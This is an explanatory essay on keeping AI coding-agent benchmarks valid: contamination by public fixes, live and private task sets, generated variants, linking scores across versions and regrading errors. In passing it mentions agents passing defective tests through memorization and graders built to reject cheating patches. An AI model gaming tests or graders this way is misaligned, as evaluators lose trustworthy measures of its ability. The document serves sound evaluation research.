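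Opus 5 failed four tasks and Fable 5.1 failed six, which is no evidence that one is better. V2 therefore can't rank the leading models. A near-perfect score shows that a system can make fully described changes in 11 public projects well enough to pass the developers' tests. Because the original fixes are older than the models, the score doesn't show how much the system relied on memory.

The Hard split is meant to restore some of the separation between systems' scores. At least two of five model families failed each of the 54 candidate tasks, and experts removed three, leaving 51. The split clearly separates Gemini 3.8 Flash from GPT-6 Astra, which do about equally well on the other 591 tasks. It doesn't separate the top four systems, and with 51 tasks, each is worth about two percentage points.

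Choosing tasks that a model failed will include some that it failed through bad luck. If the same runs count toward the published scores, the models used for selection will score too low relative to later models. The makers also edited 39 of the 51 instructions after choosing the tasks, so some tasks may no longer be hard for the reason they were chosen.

V2 is still useful for comparing cheaper systems and for checking an update to a coding product before release. If a company's updated agent fails a task that all recent systems solve, the company has probably broken something. But cleaning the old tasks has mostly confirmed that the field needs new ones to evaluate frontier systems.

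### Collecting new tasks automatically

Evaluators can avoid exposure by testing a model on tasks that appeared after its training. LiveCodeBench (2024) did this for short algorithmic problems. In May 2025, SWE-bench-Live (Zhang, He and colleagues, *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, 2025) and *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to bugs in whole repositories.

Both automate work that is slow by hand. As an example of the manual cost, Zhang and colleagues cite another benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench, whose 1,632 tasks took 68 expert annotators about a year. The automated pipelines have similar steps:

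1. Collect candidates. A program finds merged pull requests that resolve an issue and change the project's tests. SWE-rebench started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories, and its filters left about 153,400.
2. Build an environment. A model reads the project's installation files, writes the setup commands and corrects them when they fail. Old code often breaks with new versions of the packages it uses, so SWE-bench-Live lets the installer see only versions that existed at the time.
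3. Run the tests before and after the developers' fix. At least one test has to go from failing to passing. SWE-bench-Live repeats the runs and drops tasks with inconsistent results.
4. Screen the tasks. SWE-rebench has a model label each task for the clarity of the issue, the difficulty and the fairness of the tests.

SWE-rebench collected 21,336 tasks, most of them for training, and used 294 in its first benchmark. SWE-bench-Live's first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 of the 2,609 repositories that met its criteria. The pipelines favour projects that are easy to install. SWE-rebench got a working setup for at least one task in only 31% of repositories.

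The automatic screening is weak. The labelling model was trained on the human annotations for SWE-bench Verified, and it was 67% accurate at predicting whether tests were fair. It was 79% accurate at predicting whether issues were clear, but 329 of the 413 validation examples had the same label, so always guessing that label would have been right 80% of the time. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be unsolvable from the issue alone and that this can lower scores.

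### Why scores on new tasks are lower

Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run with the same harness and settings, solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of the newer tasks in SWE-bench-Live. They suggest that agents may be overfitted to SWE-bench, but their other results point mainly to the new tasks being harder.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data could have included fixes from early 2024 but hardly any from early 2025. If memorized fixes had helped much, the model should have done better on the earlier issues in SWE-bench-Live, but its score stayed about the same across the five quarters. Familiarity with the projects doesn't explain much of its score either. The model solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench and 18.89% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

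The new tasks do require larger changes. The average reference solution in SWE-bench-Live changes 102.6 lines in 3.3 files, compared with 32.8 lines in 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. Claude solved 48% of the tasks whose solution changes fewer than five lines in a single file. Its success rate fell below 10% when the solution changed more than 100 lines or at least three files.

SWE-bench Verified was also screened by humans, unlike the first release of SWE-bench-Live. GPT-4o scored about twice as high on Verified as on the original, unscreened SWE-bench, so a twofold gap between a screened set and an unscreened one is weak evidence of exposure or overfitting.

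SWE-rebench shows a similar drop, measured with one harness and five runs per task:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

The newer of the two DeepSeek versions leads the older by 4.5 points on the old tasks but is slightly behind on the new ones. Both versions faced the same change in difficulty, so the newer one may have gained more from exposure or tuning. But harder tasks can also shrink the gap between two models, and the batch was small enough for luck to explain the rest of the change. A reference group, as in the old-versus-fresh formula, helps only if the measurements are precise.

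### Live benchmarks in 2026

A new batch of tasks can change scores more than a new model does. GLM-5, an open-weight model, solved 42.1% of SWE-rebench's 48 tasks from January 2026, according to AI-Radar. SWE-rebench lists it at 62.8% on the 57 tasks from February. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 51.7% to 65.3% between the same two batches.

For the February batch, SWE-rebench changed the setup as well as the tasks. It removed worked examples from the prompt, dropped its 80-step limit, and gave agents the names and descriptions of functions that some hidden tests call. Each change is sensible, but together they make it impossible to tell whether February's tasks were easier.

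Small batches also give imprecise results. With 57 tasks, a score of 63% has a standard error of about 6 points. The error figures on the leaderboard are much smaller, 0.5 to 2.8 points, because they cover only variation between runs of the same tasks. The top ten systems were within 5.3 points of each other, so their order is weak evidence of which is better.

SWE-rebench has since moved from monthly updates to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes a set of 110 new Python tasks from March, April and part of May 2026. SWE-bench-Live announced in September 2025 that it would add 50 checked issues a month to its full set and keep two smaller sets frozen for comparisons. It added a set in several programming languages in January 2026 and one for Windows in March.

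Whether a task is fresh depends on the model being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, so its developers could have trained it on the fixes behind all 110 tasks from the spring. The frozen parts of SWE-bench-Live become less fresh as newer models come out, just as SWE-bench Verified does. Users of a live benchmark should compare the tasks' dates with the model's release date. SWE-rebench makes this easier by marking results that may be contaminated.

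Collecting tasks is cheap, but each new batch requires rerunning the models. At SWE-rebench's listed cost of $1.12 per task, five runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on 57 tasks cost about $320. Running a hundred models at that price would cost about $32,000. In the February results, 63 of the leaderboard's 97 entries had no score.

### Original tasks that stay private

Experts can write tasks whose solutions have never been public. Vrdoljak and colleagues built ExpertCrowd-SWE with engineers from the freelance network Toptal. It has 100 such tasks, 76 of which are private.

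An author submits a draft with the exact version of a project, a request written as a ticket, and a grading plan. After a reviewer approves the draft, the author builds the environment, solution and grader. Authors may not reuse a bug that someone has fixed in public or take code from an employer or client. They may use AI to set up the environment, but not to produce the idea or the solution.

The grader must give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched project and a change that only adds a comment. Thirty-five tasks also include a different correct solution that must pass, and 30 include a cheating patch that must fail. A senior engineer checks every task. Thirty-nine experts contributed, but the final 100 tasks came from only 17 of them, so a few people's habits may influence the set.

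Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, and Grok 4.6 scored 32.2%. These are averages of partial credit, and Opus 5.5 earned full credit in only 26.6% of its runs. The makers chose the tasks because they were difficult for current models, so scores would probably be higher on ordinary tickets written by the same people.

The task solutions are new, but nearly all the projects are public, and models may have learned much of their code in training. A developer could also later publish a fix for the problem a task poses, which is more likely for the tasks that started from open issues. Vrdoljak and colleagues watch the projects for overlapping changes.

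*Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses code licensed from companies and keeps it private. Its tasks include correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness scored 38.8%. With only ten tasks, the benchmark can't show whether another ten would give a similar result, even though each of eight configurations ran every task eight times.

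### Secrecy and access

Testing a model through its provider's interface exposes even private tasks to the provider. In the October 2026 evaluation of ExpertCrowd-SWE, the requests for all 100 tasks went through the model providers' interfaces, along with any project files that the agents opened. The agents could not access the reference solutions or graders, so a provider that kept the data would have the tasks and its own model's attempts, but not the answers. A contract that forbids the provider from storing or training on the data would reduce the risk, though the benchmark's owner would have trouble checking compliance.

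Repeated submissions reveal information about a test set even if nobody sees the tasks. On a private set of 76 pass-or-fail tasks, the best of 100 equally good versions of an agent could score about 14 percentage points above their average by luck alone. The owner should limit how often a developer can submit, return only a rounded total, and publish the number of attempts beside the score.

Whoever controls access can also favour a developer by giving it early results, extra attempts or a look at failed runs. An owner that sells data or services to AI companies has a conflict of interest even if it behaves well. Publishing the access rules and a log of who ran what would help. It would be better still for an outside group to hold some of the tasks and run them independently.

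Keeping tasks private makes their errors harder to find. Because the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were public, OpenAI could audit them, and Yu and colleagues could write stronger tests for them. Outsiders can check only the 24 public tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE. If those were a random sample and an auditor found no defects in them, the defect rate among the 76 private tasks could still be as high as about 12% at the 95% confidence level. Maintainers of private benchmarks should invite auditors to inspect hidden tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

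If the public and private tasks are equally hard at first, a growing gap between later models' scores on the two sets is a sign that the public tasks have entered training data.

### Generating and altering tasks

Real fixes appear only as fast as people write them, and hiring experts is expensive. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) therefore learns from past fixes to produce new tasks that can be run and graded. An earlier generated set, SWE-smith, has 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, according to Zhang and colleagues. People who generate tasks usually check that each one runs and that its reference solution passes, but these checks can't show that the new tasks test the same capability as the original ones.

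Suppose, for example, that an airline refunds tickets only within 24 hours of booking. In the original task, a customer who booked 20 hours ago asks for a refund, and the agent has to find the booking, check the time, cancel the ticket and return the money. A program creates a variant by changing the booking time to 30 hours ago. The customer's message, the rules and the tools stay the same, but the agent now has to refuse.

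The original tests whether the agent can carry out a transaction, while the variant tests whether it applies a rule. If the grader checks only the booking database, an agent that does nothing passes the variant. With booking times picked at random from the past 48 hours, about half the new tasks would require a refusal. The do-nothing agent would then score about 50% on the new set, compared with 0% on a set of valid requests, although the two sets are supposed to be equivalent.

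The makers can prevent this by fixing the share of tasks that require each kind of action and generating variants within each kind. They should also run the do-nothing agent again and have people solve a sample of originals and variants to compare their difficulty.

An easy way to generate new coding tasks is to break working code and ask the agent to repair it. The bug is new, but the correct code is the public version from before the change, so a model may have memorized it. Generated bugs may also be simpler than real ones. Changing one comparison from "less than" to "greater than" can make a test fail, but an agent can find the change with little understanding of how the parts of the program fit together. Zhang and colleagues also say that synthetic tasks may not capture the complexity of bugs written by people.

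### Building a harder version

A harder version of a test set needs a deliberate source of difficulty. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* uses vaguer requests and bugs that an agent can find only by running the software. Its feature requests read like messages to a colleague, while the SWE-Bench Pro instruction that Snorkel AI shows as an example of the older style has 6,008 characters and about 39 code symbols.

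A short request can be fulfilled by many designs, and tests written in advance would reject some good ones. Senior SWE-Bench therefore has an agent write tests tailored to each submitted solution, following recipes from experts. A separate score also accounts for code quality.

Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of the new version's tasks in one attempt when Snorkel AI (2026) counted only working behaviour, compared with 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The new version therefore leaves more room for improvement. It also tests judgement about what a user wants, which SWE-Bench Pro mostly left out, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The grading agent is a new source of error because it might write stricter tests for one solution than for another. Grading the same solution several times would show how much this matters.

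A benchmark can easily be made harder in ways unrelated to skill. ExpertCrowd-SWE excludes tasks that depend on facts missing from the project or that accept only one implementation without indicating which. It allows difficulty that comes from work across several parts of a program, real trade-offs, unwritten conventions that an agent can discover in the code, and early decisions that affect later steps. If every agent scores zero on a task, the benchmark's makers must check the task before keeping it, because a broken grader gives the same result.

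### A maintenance schedule

For a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, a reasonable schedule might look like this:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before release | Have someone solve each task without seeing the solution; set aside private tasks; publish the rules for retiring tasks |
| When a new leading model appears | Read its failed runs and a sample of its passes; repeat the checks for shortcuts and exposure; compare public with private scores |
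| Every three months | Rerun all reference solutions; search for newly published fixes; update the list of known defects |
| Once a year, or when the leaders tie | Add a batch of audited tasks, retire old ones and release a numbered version |
| When someone reports a serious defect | Suspend the task, investigate, and regrade the saved runs |

New models are the most useful trigger for a refresh, because they reach parts of a task that weaker ones never did. Maintainers should budget for this work from the start. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, auditing 200 suspect tasks took 400 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work for two people.

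Each version should come with a public record of the changes. Ganhotra also recommends that leaderboards disclose the hidden requirements in their tests. Disclosure helps people interpret old scores, but it would make tasks still in use easier. Maintainers should therefore either add the requirements to the task instructions or wait to publish them until the tasks are retired.

### When to retire a task

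The maintainers should decide on the rules before they see how a change would affect the ranking. These five would cover most cases:

- Remove a task if its grader is wrong and nobody can repair it without giving away the solution.
- Stop using a private task for new models once its solution becomes public. Scores from models trained earlier remain valid.
- Retire a task if the work it represents has disappeared, for example because nobody uses the software any more.
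- Keep a task that every leading agent solves if it still separates cheaper systems or helps to detect faults in updates. Leave it out of the ranking of leaders only if a written rule says so.
- Never remove a task just because a particular model fails it. Look for a defect first, and apply the same standard to tasks the model passes.

Higher scores on a whole benchmark can eventually become a bad sign. Vals AI, an independent tester, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on SWE-bench Verified as of September 2026. If that run used all 500 tasks with their original tests, Opus 5 failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks in which OpenAI had found serious defects, mostly overly strict tests. Opus 5 may have passed some of these by guessing well, but memorization is a likely explanation for so many passes.

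Vals AI no longer runs the set on new models but keeps the old results online. Epoch AI has kept the benchmark on its site.

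## Keeping scores comparable across versions

Refreshing a benchmark keeps its scores meaningful, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones, because a higher score may only mean that the new tasks are easier. School testing has had this problem for decades. Zwick (1992) says that a basic dilemma for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American schoolchildren know, is how to measure change while keeping up with new curricula and testing methods.

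Even small changes to a test can make its scores hard to compare across versions. In 1986, NAEP's reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell implausibly far in two years. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports the official explanation that the old questions had probably become harder in a new context. The conclusion was, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* reports that NAEP then split into two tests, one that stays nearly the same to show trends and another that changes with the curriculum.

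AI developers have mostly changed how they test agents from one flagship model to the next. Dong, Zhan and Hu examined 57 model cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model, for flagship models that seven labs released between 2024 and 2026. Only a third of a card's results on agent benchmarks used the same benchmark, version, subset and harness as the lab's previous flagship. Developers can have good reasons to switch, such as exposure of the test set, but for the other two thirds of results, readers can't tell from the scores alone how much the new model has improved.

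### How linking works

Linking puts scores from two versions on one scale. Suppose last year's models averaged 60% on version 1 and this year's models average 60% on version 2. This year's models may be no better, or they may be much better and version 2's tasks harder. Telling these cases apart requires an anchor, something the two versions have in common.

Anchors can be tasks that appear in both versions or systems that take both. School tests usually rely on shared questions, because few pupils can sit every test. AI models can, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a group of models that answered every question to link the parts of a benchmark. With anchor systems, the procedure is:

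1. Choose several systems from different developers, with scores from low to high. Fix the model version, harness and budget of each.
2. Run all of them on both versions, several times per task.
3. Estimate from their results how much harder the new version is.
4. Use that difference to convert new systems' scores to the old scale.
5. Leave out one anchor system at a time and check whether the others predict its score on the new version.

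With anchor tasks, every system tested on the new version also attempts some old tasks, so nobody has to rerun old models, which providers may have withdrawn. Including open-weight models among the anchor systems also helps, since anyone with a copy can keep running them.

The simplest item response model, the Rasch model, gives a way to estimate the difference in difficulty:

$\text{logit}\,P = \theta - b, \qquad \text{logit}\,P = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$

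*P* is the probability that an agent solves a task, *θ* is the agent's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the agent succeeds half the time. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change *P*, so the evaluator has to choose a zero point, such as the average difficulty of version 1.

The fraction *P*/(1 − *P*) is the odds of success. Making a task harder by 1.1 units divides the odds by about 3, whatever the agent's ability. Suppose two anchor systems get these scores:

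| System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor A | 75% | 50% | 3 to 1 becomes 1 to 1 |
| Anchor B | 50% | 25% | 1 to 1 becomes 1 to 3 |

Although both systems lost 25 percentage points on version 2, an evaluator cannot convert every score between versions by adding or subtracting 25 points. A new model that scores 90% on version 2 would get 115% on version 1, and a model that scores 10% on version 1 would get −15% on version 2.

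Working with odds avoids this. The new model's odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1, or 96.4%, and the weak model's odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 27, or 3.6%. The same difference in difficulty changes a score by 25 points in the middle of the scale but by only about 6 points for these two models.

The Rasch model describes single tasks, so applying it to a whole score treats all the tasks in a version as equally hard. If difficulty varies a lot, estimating it for each task is better. The link also adds error. With 500 tasks in each version, the estimate from one anchor system near the middle of the scale has a standard error of about 0.14 units, or roughly 3 percentage points. More anchor systems reduce this error only partly, because they all attempt the same tasks.

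Rerunning a few anchor systems may be enough to link scores when the versions are similar. Dong, Zhan and Hu linked an old half of ALE-Bench, the set of programming contests, to a harder new half by rerunning three agents as anchors. This came within 1 to 3 points of the accuracy of rerunning every old model. But this was an easy case, because both halves came from the same benchmark and used the same kind of grading.

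Their graded score also has two anchors within each task: the baseline result, which defines 0, and the reference result, which defines 1. They freeze and date these values because updating the reference with each new record would lower old scores even though the agents hadn't changed. Running times depend on the hardware, so they rerun the baseline and reference programs on the machine used to test the agents and use only the ratios of the running times.

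### What breaks a link

Exposure can make an anchor task easier without any gain in the ability it measures. Kolen repeats Zwick's example of a NAEP science question about acid rain, which pupils answered better over the years, presumably because the news covered the subject more. If the same happens to a benchmark's anchor tasks, the new tasks look harder than they are, and the converted scores for new models are too high.

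An evaluator can look for anchor tasks that have become much easier relative to the rest and drop them. This fails if all the anchor tasks have become easier together, which could happen with SWE-bench because its fixes are all public, so anchor tasks should stay private. Similarly, if anchor systems trained on the old tasks but not the new ones, part of their drop in score comes from losing that advantage rather than from harder tasks.

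A change in evaluation software can also look like a change in task difficulty. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated its estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new evaluation software. To separate the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. Two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software, but METR concluded that the software explained only a small share of the changes in its estimates.

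With the new tasks, the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. For the period since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the leading models' time horizon fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Some of the shifts are noise, but no single correction could both lower GPT-4's result and raise GPT-5's.

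METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. To extend the trend back to 2019, it combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models. The doubling time on this combined trend was 196 days, the same as before, but the early estimates couldn't have changed because METR didn't measure those models again.

A link also fails if the new version tests a different capability. Suppose version 1 contains detailed bug reports and version 2 contains vague feature requests. A model that is good at guessing what users want may lose 5 points, while a model that programs equally well but guesses worse loses 25. Converting scores by the average loss of 15 points would be wrong by 10 points for each model. Evaluators should estimate the difference in difficulty separately for each developer's models. If the estimates differ by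 more than chance would explain, it is better to start a new series than to convert the scores.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies linking to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Few models have taken all the tests, but enough have taken several to connect them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

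$P_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope, which determines how fast scores rise with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on this scale, 145.4, but different slopes. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is near its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capabilities.

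Because this scale can be stretched as well as shifted, it needs two fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index treats the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, as separate benchmarks. If a model has taken both, only the corrected version counts. In the original, 43% of the problems in the three lower tiers had errors, so Epoch AI treats 57% as the highest possible score on those tiers and rescales a score of 40% to 40/57, or 70%. This assumes that models fail the faulty problems, which is plausible when the answer key is wrong. It would be a poor assumption for SWE-bench Verified, where agents pass many tasks with defective tests.

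*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method and its limits. The method gives each model a single number, which can't show what the model is especially good at. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images. The method also probably overestimates the difficulty of new, hard benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

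*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that combining so many benchmarks makes the index harder to interpret than a time horizon. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that new data can also change a model's published value even if nobody has retested the model, so anyone who cites the index should give the date. The index is most useful for following broad progress after individual benchmarks saturate.

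### Regrading is a new measurement

When benchmark makers correct a grader, they can use it to rescore saved runs, which is much cheaper than running the agents again. But the corrected grader may misread the old records. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) checked the published records of two leaderboards, τ²-bench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), without running any agents.

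On τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, regrading had very different effects in three areas:

| Area | What changed | Effect of regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Corrected grading code, with a warning that scores were not comparable | Reversed 4 of 136 pairs of submissions; Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks, with no such warning | Changed 77 of 800 verdicts; models' scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points |
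| Telecom | The program misread how four sets of runs had been recorded | Lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points |

In the telecom runs, the agent worked alone and also used the customer's tools. The regrading program identified such runs by the agent's name, but these four files used a slightly different name, so the program rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Every action that needed those tools failed, and the program issued warnings but still produced a score.

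HAL shows that the original score can be wrong too. On the 41 airline tasks that involve the booking database, its general-purpose harness scored 13 points lower across nine models than a harness designed for τ-bench. The grader ran only when a conversation ended in a particular way, so it graded only 51% of the general harness's runs, compared with 98% of the specialised harness's. HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded those runs under the benchmark's own rule, the general harness's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

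Many of the extra tasks the general harness passed were no-change tasks, which even an agent that does nothing can pass. On tasks that required a change, its score rose only from 28% to 33%.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but left the archived scores unchanged. Liu also had to correct the audit, because its first version counted 73 graded runs as ungraded.

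Before regrading, maintainers should run the old grader on the saved files and confirm that it reproduces the recorded scores. They can then change the grading code and the task criteria separately to see how each affects the scores. Liu recommends publishing the changes task by task, stopping if too many replayed actions fail, and reporting the share of runs that reached the grader. If the results still aren't comparable, the versions need separate leaderboards, which τ²-bench introduced with its 2.0 release.

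### What a report should disclose

Readers can link or regrade scores only if they know how the evaluator produced them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model that differed by about ten points. The scores came from different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still couldn't tell which one to cite.

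They then scored twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each described the benchmark, harness, model settings, cost and types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older, simpler benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact software environment by a digest, a code computed from its contents. Several gave only a tag, a name that can later point to different software.

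In this small pilot, one person scored each paper once, and such judgments vary between scorers. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), two people independently judged nine HAL configurations and agreed on 77% of 117 items. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also scored the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so their averages don't show how well later model announcements describe their runs. The findings that costs and digests were missing are more reliable than the averages, because they depend less on where a scorer draws the line between partial and full disclosure.

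A report of an agent benchmark score should include at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Version | Exact release of the tasks and date of the run |
| Subset | Number of tasks, and the reason for leaving any out |
| Harness | Version, prompt, tools, internet access and digest of the environment |
| Budget | Model settings, limits on tokens and steps, attempts per task and actual cost |
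| Grader | Exact version, share of runs graded and any regrading |
| Audit results | Who checked the tasks, how they chose which to check and what they found |
| Exposure checks | Dates of the tasks and the model's training data, methods used and tasks flagged |
| Scores | Results on the full and cleaned sets, with error bars |

UIUC Kang Lab's checklist also asks for the results of trivial agents.

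Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified gives the reason for leaving out some tasks, the token limits and a number for each version of the evaluation. After upgrading the evaluation in February 2026, Epoch AI reran key models and removed older results from the default graph. Other developers have used different subsets of the tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477, for example, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

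The audit trail that Ganhotra proposes would also cover scores on companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE but didn't describe the tasks or how anyone had checked them. A company may have good reasons to keep the tasks private, but it could still publish their number and type, the defect rate and the grading method.

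### Publishing labels for individual tasks

Labels that identify the faulty tasks let other developers recalculate their scores, but they could also help future models pass, depending on how much they reveal. Describing a task's hidden tests as too strict reveals little, but mentioning that they import a function called `get_annotation` shows an agent how to pass.

The tests and reference solutions for SWE-bench Verified are already public, so withholding the task numbers and types of defect protects very little. The auditors should publish both, but detailed explanations can wait until the maintainers have repaired or retired the faulty tasks.

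Even a short explanation can reveal what a task in a private benchmark is about. The benchmark's owner can instead publish the number of defects of each type and calculate the cleaned scores itself, while an outside auditor checks the labels. Whether a benchmark is public or private, its maintainers should finalize the cleaned set before they calculate anyone's score on it.
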